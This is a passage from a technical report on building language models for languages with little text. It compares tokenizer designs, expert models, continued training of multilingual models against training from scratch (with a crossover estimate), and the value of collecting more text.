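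*Equity with Efficiency* (2026) compared MYTE and the Byte Latent Transformer with ordinary and parity-aware BPE in 11 South-East Asian languages, using the same data for all four. Of the three designs meant to treat languages more equally, MYTE did best at translation and at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it used more computation and compressed text less. The Byte Latent Transformer did worse on the tasks. The researchers attribute this to its helper model, which was trained on too little text in the smaller languages to divide it well. A shortage of training text can therefore affect how a model splits text even when there is no vocabulary. The researchers recommend parity-aware BPE as the default.

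H-Net, the design in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to divide the text during its ordinary training, without a separate helper. It predicts text better than standard models with tokenizers. *H-Net++* (2025) adapts it to Persian and reaches 1.183 bits per byte, compared with 1.256 for the original H-Net and 1.342 for a Persian version of GPT-2.

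That improvement is much larger than most tokenizer changes bring, though the models differ in more than how they split text. Persian also has plenty of text. H-Net has to learn good boundaries from its training text, so it could have the same problem as the Byte Latent Transformer in a language with only a few megabytes of it.

### Larger models and separate experts

A larger model is the most direct remedy for crowding, but every user then pays to run it.

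Developers can instead give languages their own parts of a model. In 2022, Pfeiffer and colleagues proposed a shared model with a small module for each language. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) went further and used separate expert models for different parts of a multilingual text collection. Dag and colleagues later applied the same idea with mixture-of-experts models, which contain the experts within a single model. These models removed most of the loss from adding languages.

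Experts save computation but not memory. Gnani.AI's model uses about 3.3 billion parameters for each token but has to store almost 32 billion. Strictly separate modules also limit languages with little text, because a module that only Basque uses can learn only from Basque text. The large languages gain the most from separation, which protects them from interference by other languages. Basque can benefit from other languages only through the parts of the model it shares with them.

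Separate vocabularies can cause similar problems. Signe and colleagues tested translation with a model trained by sampling from the separate vocabularies. It scored 34.5 from English to German, compared with 37.5 for their baseline, and 4.2 from Czech to Bulgarian, compared with 16.0. Multiple-choice scores had hardly differed between shared and separate vocabularies, so those tests can miss a serious fault.

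### Starting from a multilingual model

A developer who cares about one language can train a model for it from scratch or further train an existing multilingual model on that language. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches for eight languages, using models with two billion parameters. The multilingual models were better at first, but the models trained from scratch caught up after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

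They also estimated how the crossover depends on the size of the model. Training from scratch overtakes once it has used

C = 1,113,708 × N^1.65

operations, where N is the number of parameters. (The paper prints this constant in two versions, and only this one agrees with its results at two billion parameters.) Since training takes about 6 × N × D operations for D tokens, the crossover comes at

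D = 185,618 × N^0.65

| Parameters | Tokens at the crossover |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 29 billion |
| 500 million | 84 billion |
| 1 billion | 131 billion |
| 2 billion | 206 billion |

Most languages will never have that much text. *HPLT 3.0* has 73 billion tokens of Finnish and 3.2 billion of Basque. To reach even the lowest crossover, a model with two billion parameters would have to read all the Finnish text twice or all the Basque text 45 times. Even for a model with 100 million parameters, the crossover is about nine times the Basque text.

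Longpre and colleagues did not account for repeated text in this estimate. A model trained from scratch catches up with one that starts from a multilingual model by learning from fresh text, and after many passes over the same text it has little left to learn. For Basque, a model trained from scratch would therefore probably never catch up, and the multilingual model is the better start at any useful size.

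The comparison leaves out the resources needed to train the multilingual model, which is reasonable when somebody has already published one. It also covers only languages in the starting model's training text. A language missing from that text would presumably gain less.

A model built from a multilingual one also inherits its tokenizer. Raj and colleagues show how to reduce the vocabulary's disadvantage afterwards, but their method needs a lot of text. FineWeb2 has 240 million words of Amharic, or roughly half a billion tokens at two tokens per word. Training only the new vocabulary entries on 2.7 billion tokens, as Gnani.AI did with its eight Indian languages, would take five or six passes through all the Amharic text. For a language with a few million words of text, adding the missing characters is probably the most that can be done.

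Some developers still train models from scratch. *Pearl-Chat* (2026) describes a model for Luganda, a language of Uganda, with a vocabulary of only 8,192 entries built only for that language. Such a model doesn't have to share its vocabulary or capacity with other languages, and it can be small enough to run cheaply. But it also learns nothing from Swahili or English.

### What would more text do?

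Effective data lets us compare some of these remedies with collecting more text. The last column below shows how much each change would reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited text, according to the Chinchilla law with β again set to 0.3.

| Change | Equivalent to multiplying the language's text by | Reduction in that part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adding similar languages, with a million tokens of one's own (Chang and colleagues) | 1.33 | 8% |
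| Collecting as much text again | 2 | 19% |
| Adding English to 200 million tokens of Arabic (Jeha and colleagues) | 3.2 | 29% |
| Collecting nine times as much again | 10 | 50% |

The two sharing results are the best cases from their experiments, and the models differed greatly in size. Still, in a model with more than a billion parameters, adding English text helped Arabic more than doubling the Arabic text would have, and English text is easy to get.

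Nobody has put the tokenizer remedies on this scale. The nearest comparison comes from the experiment with parallel tokenizers. With half of the labelled data, switching to the new vocabularies raised the average score by 1.3 points, less than half of the 3.0 points gained by keeping the old tokenizer and using all the labelled data. However, extra labels for a task may not have the same effect as extra text for general training.

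For languages with more text, a tokenizer built for the language can help more than additional text, as it did for question answering in tests by Rust and colleagues. Developers working on such a language should change the tokenizer first, especially since a faulty pre-tokenization rule takes minutes to correct.

Removing the token premium for a language with little text would lower its users' bills, but the model would have no more text to learn from. Doubling the text would improve the model, but users would still pay the premium. The extra text could also make a larger vocabulary usable, since Tamil's oversized vocabulary did less harm when the model had more distinct text.

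The kind of text matters as well as the amount, since much of the text in small languages comes from Bible sites or Wikipedia. A few thousand pages of news, conversation or schoolbooks would teach a model words that it can't learn from any tokenizer or from training again on the same scripture.
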